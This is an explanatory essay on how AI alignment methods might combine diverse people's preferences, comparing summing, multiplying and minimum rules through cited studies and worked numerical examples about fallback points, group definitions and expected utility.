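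*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), by Chakraborty and colleagues, uses the minimum rule. Their method infers groups with different preferences from the ratings, so it doesn't require data on who belongs to which group. In one test, the majority and the minority differed over whether text should be positive or concise, and the trained model produced text that was both. This was a fairly easy case, because a sentence can be both positive and short.

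*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same family of rules to an earlier step, deciding whose opinions to collect. AI models guess how each person would answer, and a limited budget pays for real answers to some of the questions. Each person has a score for how accurately the training data reflect their preferences, and the designer decides how much priority low scores get by setting the inequality-aversion parameter (α). In one setting α was 6, so a person with a score of 0.7 had about two and a half times the priority of a person with 0.9. Real answers to 20 per cent of the questions then closed 75 to 86 per cent of the gap in accuracy between training on AI guesses alone and training on real answers alone. However, the people in this test were simulated.

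A designer can also keep the sum and limit how much anyone loses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find the model with the largest weighted sum of gains that doesn't harm any person or group by more than a set amount. Making that limit as strict as achievable gives the minimum rule. A sum with a loss limit resembles the income floors that most groups chose behind a veil of ignorance, and it may be easier to explain than a product.

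These methods have not replaced pooling. Both Halpern and colleagues and Wojtowicz and colleagues still describe pooled ratings as the standard approach in 2026.

### How often the rules disagree

The choice between the sum and the product matters little if they nearly always pick the same option, so Moore and colleagues looked for conflicts between them in three existing datasets. Value Kaleidoscope lists the values for and against an action, such as telling a lie to protect a friend. NLPositionality records how acceptable people of different backgrounds find various behaviours. The Moral Machine survey asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should save.

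| Dataset | What Moore and colleagues treat as groups | Conflicts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope | Values | 1,521 of 98,694 | 1.5% |
| NLPositionality | Demographic groups | 3 of 291 | 1.0% |
| Moral Machine | Countries, five at a time | 89 of 12,600 | 0.7% |

The paper gives 15 per cent for Value Kaleidoscope, but its own count works out at 1.5 per cent. It describes the figures as rough estimates that depend heavily on how one turns the data into numbers. It also notes that even a small share can mean many conflicts, since at 1 per cent a system that makes a million decisions a day would face 10,000.

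The counts of conflicts may be low partly because of the scale. In the published examples from Value Kaleidoscope and the Moral Machine, outcomes run from 1 to about 2, because Moore and colleagues' version of the product doesn't work well below 1. On such a narrow scale, the product behaves much like the sum. For example, both rules rank outcomes of 2 and 1 above outcomes of 1.4 and 1.4. If 1 is the fallback point, the gains are 1 and 0 for the first pair and 0.4 and 0.4 for the second, so multiplying gains ranks the second pair higher. Multiplying gains instead of outcomes would probably have produced more conflicts.

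Some of the data also weren't about groups of people. In one example from Value Kaleidoscope, Owen wants to send flowers to his friend Jake's girlfriend in Jake's name, to patch up the relationship. The "groups" are values such as friendship and privacy, and each value's relevance is used as its size. Moore and colleagues report that, with ten values, the sum comes out against sending the flowers and the product comes out in favor. Their published list has an eleventh value, honesty, and both rules come out against sending the flowers if honesty is included.

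Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a language model to write statements that a group with differing opinions could agree on. A reward model predicted how far each person would agree with each draft, and the system ranked the drafts by the sum, product or minimum of these predictions. According to Moore and colleagues, the three versions performed similarly, and all did better than a model that ignored individual preferences. The differences may have been small because every draft was already an attempt at agreement, so few would have pleased most of the group and angered the rest. When Bakker and colleagues left some members' opinions out, those members were more likely to disagree with the result. Including everyone's opinions may therefore have mattered more than the choice of rule.

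Different rules produce more different results when people disagree more. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) study systems that rank options by a fixed set of weights, such as how much a patient's age should count. They compared five ways of combining people's preferred weights, none of them the product rule, on three real datasets, including the Moral Machine's. They tested whether, for instance, a group that makes up 30 per cent of the population agrees with at least 30 per cent of the system's pairwise choices. All five methods passed easily on the original data, but their results diverged sharply when the researchers selected people who disagreed more.

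The usual method, averaging everyone's weights, can fail badly. If 51 per cent of people want exactly the opposite of what the other 49 per cent want, the average points entirely in the majority's direction and the minority loses every time. So a low conflict rate among people who mostly agree doesn't show that the choice of rule is unimportant.

### Whether designers should follow people's judgments

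A system that decides for people without asking them has more legitimacy if they think its rule for balancing their interests is fair. They may also be more willing to accept its decisions. But the people who preferred the product rule's option in Moore and colleagues' survey were outsiders with no stake in the outcome, so their answers don't show that a group that gets a poor result would accept it more readily under the product rule than under another rule.

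In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) offer a more principled argument. Two of them, Levine and Choi, also wrote the study of compromise. They propose that AI systems should act on the agreements that the affected people would reach under fair conditions. Under such an agreement, no party can simply impose its view, and everyone can expect to be better off than without it.

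Real negotiations are slow, so the system would use them only when the stakes are high enough. Otherwise it could simulate the negotiation, predict what would happen if everyone followed a given rule, or apply a rule from an earlier agreement. These shortcuts are "resource-rational" if the effort they save is worth the loss of accuracy. Levine and colleagues suggest the product of gains as one way to express the ideal mathematically.

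A designer could accept this proposal and still use the sum for routine decisions. One of the shortcuts uses weights that people have agreed on in advance. Levine and colleagues think equal weights may be a reasonable default, and with those the system would add up everyone's welfare. The proposal may also choose a different outcome than the product would if the simulated negotiators behave like real people, who often settled on equal earnings in the bargaining experiments.

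A designer also has reasons not to follow people's judgments. These judgments may be mistaken. For example, Greene and Baron's participants treated well-being itself as having diminishing value, perhaps because they were used to thinking about money. A designer also has to estimate gains from clicks, whereas participants in the survey saw exact figures. When a gain is small, an error in estimating it affects the product more than the sum, because mistaking a gain of 1 for a gain of 2 doubles the product but adds only 1 to the sum. Finally, a popular rule can be unjust, especially towards people the majority doesn't care about.

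A designer who wants to follow people's judgments won't find a single rule in them. People gave different answers for the same gains depending on whether the good was a vitamin or a treat. It may therefore be easier to have people judge the system's decisions in a particular setting than to find one formula for every setting.

### The case for adding anyway

A utilitarian designer can account for diminishing value without multiplication, by converting days and dollars into estimates of well-being before adding them. Wojtowicz and colleagues use Harsanyi's theorem to defend weighted sums.

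The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt also prefer the sum. They were writing about how one person should choose between conflicting moral theories, which raises much the same mathematical problem. Moore and colleagues report that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object to the product because it is conservative, tending to rule out options that leave anyone with very little for the sake of a larger total. Suppose one option gives nine groups 100 points each and a tenth group 1 point, and another gives all ten groups 64 points. The second option has the larger product, even though its total is 640 rather than 901. Nine groups give up 36 points each so that the tenth can gain 63. A contractualist would reply that the tenth group has little reason to agree to the first option.

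Repetition strengthens the case for the sum. Most people in the survey preferred 51 points for each of three groups to 101, 101 and 1. Suppose a system faces that choice three times, and a different group would get the 1 each time. Every group ends up with 203 points if the system always picks the larger total, but only 153 if it always picks the equal option. A designer who applied the product rule to each group's total over time would therefore make the same choices as a utilitarian.

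This argument fails if the same group loses every time, because the totals would then be 303, 303 and 3. Baharav and colleagues warn that a fixed rule may repeatedly override the same people. A designer therefore needs to know whether the losing group changes from one decision to the next, which the survey's isolated problems can't show.

### Who sets the fallback point

Anyone who multiplies gains has to decide what counts as no gain. Moore and colleagues argue that this isn't a serious problem, because someone who can estimate the value of each option can also estimate the value of doing nothing. But "doing nothing" could mean keeping the current version of the system, refusing to answer or having no system at all. People who do well under the current arrangement will want gains to be measured from it, because the product rule then never leaves them worse off than they are now.

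Wojtowicz and colleagues measure gains relative to a random choice between the two available options. This baseline treats everyone alike, but it wouldn't work with the product rule for a single question. If two users want opposite things, either option leaves one of them worse off than a coin toss would, so the product rule excludes both. The rule would have to cover many questions together, so that each user could give way on some and get their way on others.

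In Zhong and colleagues' method, the zero comes from a constant that the designer adds to everyone's rewards to keep them positive. Comparisons between responses reveal only differences in reward, so no amount of data can show what the constant should be. Suppose the estimates give two parties rewards of 4 and 0 for one response and 1.5 each for another. The constant can change which response the product rule picks:

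| Constant | First response | Product | Second response | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 1 | 5 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 5 | 9 and 5 | 45 | 6.5 and 6.5 | 42.25 |

With a large enough constant, the product rule almost always agrees with the sum. A designer could therefore claim to use the product rule while nearly always choosing the largest total. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the constant can change the outcome, and their guarantees hold only for the constant the designer fixes. Designers can at least try several plausible fallback points and report whether the decision changes.

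### Scores without a common unit

The unit of reward is a problem for the sum rule because a standard reward model sets it by how consistently people choose. A one-point gap between two responses means that a person chooses the better one 73 per cent of the time, and a two-point gap means 88 per cent. If two people care equally but one of them clicks carelessly, the careless person's rewards will look smaller and count for less in the total.

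The designer can instead rescale everyone's gains before adding them. Peitler and Schlag give an example about prices. A seller can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Their gain is the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay:

| Prices | Students' gain | Adults' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 and $35 | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 |
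| $30 for everyone | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 |

The single price gives the larger total gain in dollars. Peitler and Schlag divide each group's gain by what it would gain if the seller charged only the cost of production, which is zero here. On this scale, separate prices give each group 0.25, while the single price gives students about 0.06 and adults 0.33. Separate prices therefore have the larger total if the groups are equally large. The product rule favors separate prices on either scale, because the single price cuts the students' gain by three quarters and raises the adults' by less than a third.

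The drawback of rescaling is that a user who mildly prefers one font to another would count as much as a user who needs large type to read at all. Peitler and Schlag also warn that a planner who can freely choose what to measure gains against can justify almost any decision.

The product rule picks the same option whatever units each person's gains are measured in, but only if no other quantities enter the calculation. Levine and colleagues' formula subtracts the cost of reaching a decision from the expected product of gains. If one person's gains are measured on a scale with ten times as many points, the product becomes ten times as large while the cost stays the same. A long negotiation might then seem worthwhile only because of the scale.

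### What counts as a group

Suppose a system serves one group of 90 people and another of 10, and has two options. The first gives each person in the large group 10 points and each person in the small group 2. The second gives each person in the large group 8 points and each person in the small group 6.

| Rule | First option | Second option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, weighted by size | 920 | 780 | First |
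| Product of the two groups' gains | 20 | 48 | Second |
| Product, weighted by size | $10^{90} \times 2^{10}$ | $8^{90} \times 6^{10}$ | First |

The size-weighted product is nearly 9,000 times as large for the first option as for the second. This product would favour the second option only if the small group made up more than about 17 per cent of the population, and the size-weighted sum would favour it only if that group made up more than a third. With groups of 90 and 10, a size-weighted rule picks the second option only if α is about 1.6 or more. Whether the designer counts each group equally or each person equally can therefore matter more than whether the designer adds or multiplies.

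Moore and colleagues asked participants only about groups of equal size, so their survey can't show which version people prefer. Participants may have chosen the even option to protect every group, however small, or because they cared about each person in the group that would otherwise lose. An experimenter could find out by showing people the two options above and varying the group sizes.

If each group counts once, the result also depends on how people are divided into groups. Suppose the designer splits the 90 people into five groups of 18. The first option now wins, with a product of 200,000 against 196,608 for the second, although nobody's gain has changed. Weighting each group by its size avoids this problem when everyone within a group gains the same amount, but it gives a small minority much less protection.

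Larger groups can hide disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani describe a hypothetical model that predicts the opinions of two equally large groups. An answer is preferred by 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other. The model swaps these figures, yet its overall prediction of 50 per cent is correct. Checking the smaller groups separately would reveal the mistake, but they have fewer respondents, so estimates of what they want are less reliable. Zhong and colleagues leave the parties and their weights for someone else to decide.

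### The conflict with expected utility

Designers of AI systems often want them to follow the axioms of expected utility. Peitler and Schlag point out that the product rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule are both well known to conflict with these axioms, and they use a coin toss to prove it.

Suppose one option gives two users gains of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. A coin toss between the two gives each user an expected gain of ½. Both rules rank the toss above either option. But a system that follows the axioms maximises an average score, so the toss scores halfway between the two options and can't score higher than both.

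In practice, a designer who wants to multiply gains has to decide whether to do so before or after chance has played its part. Zhong and colleagues multiply each party's average gain across all prompts, while Levine and colleagues take the average of the products. The two methods can disagree. Suppose the alternative to the coin toss is a certain gain of 0.4 for each user:

| Method | Coin toss | Certain gain of 0.4 each | Choice |
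|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the expected gains | 0.25 | 0.16 | Coin toss |
| Average the products | 0 | 0.16 | Certain gain |

Averaging the products obeys the axioms, but the system then rejects the coin toss even though both users would expect to gain more from it. Multiplying expected gains follows the users' preference but makes the system inconsistent over time. Once the coin has landed, one user is due to get everything and the product is zero, so the system would toss again unless its designer made it stick to the first result. Multiplying expected gains also gives the same score to a reasonable compromise on every prompt as to favouring one group on half the prompts and the other group on the rest, as long as the average gains are the same.

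A designer can avoid these problems by adding gains, either as they are or after rescaling them as Peitler and Schlag recommend. But under the sum rule, the coin toss scores no higher than giving everything to the first user. The pairs in the bargaining experiments who played rock-paper-scissors for the larger amount evidently saw a difference between leaving the outcome to chance and just giving one person the larger amount.
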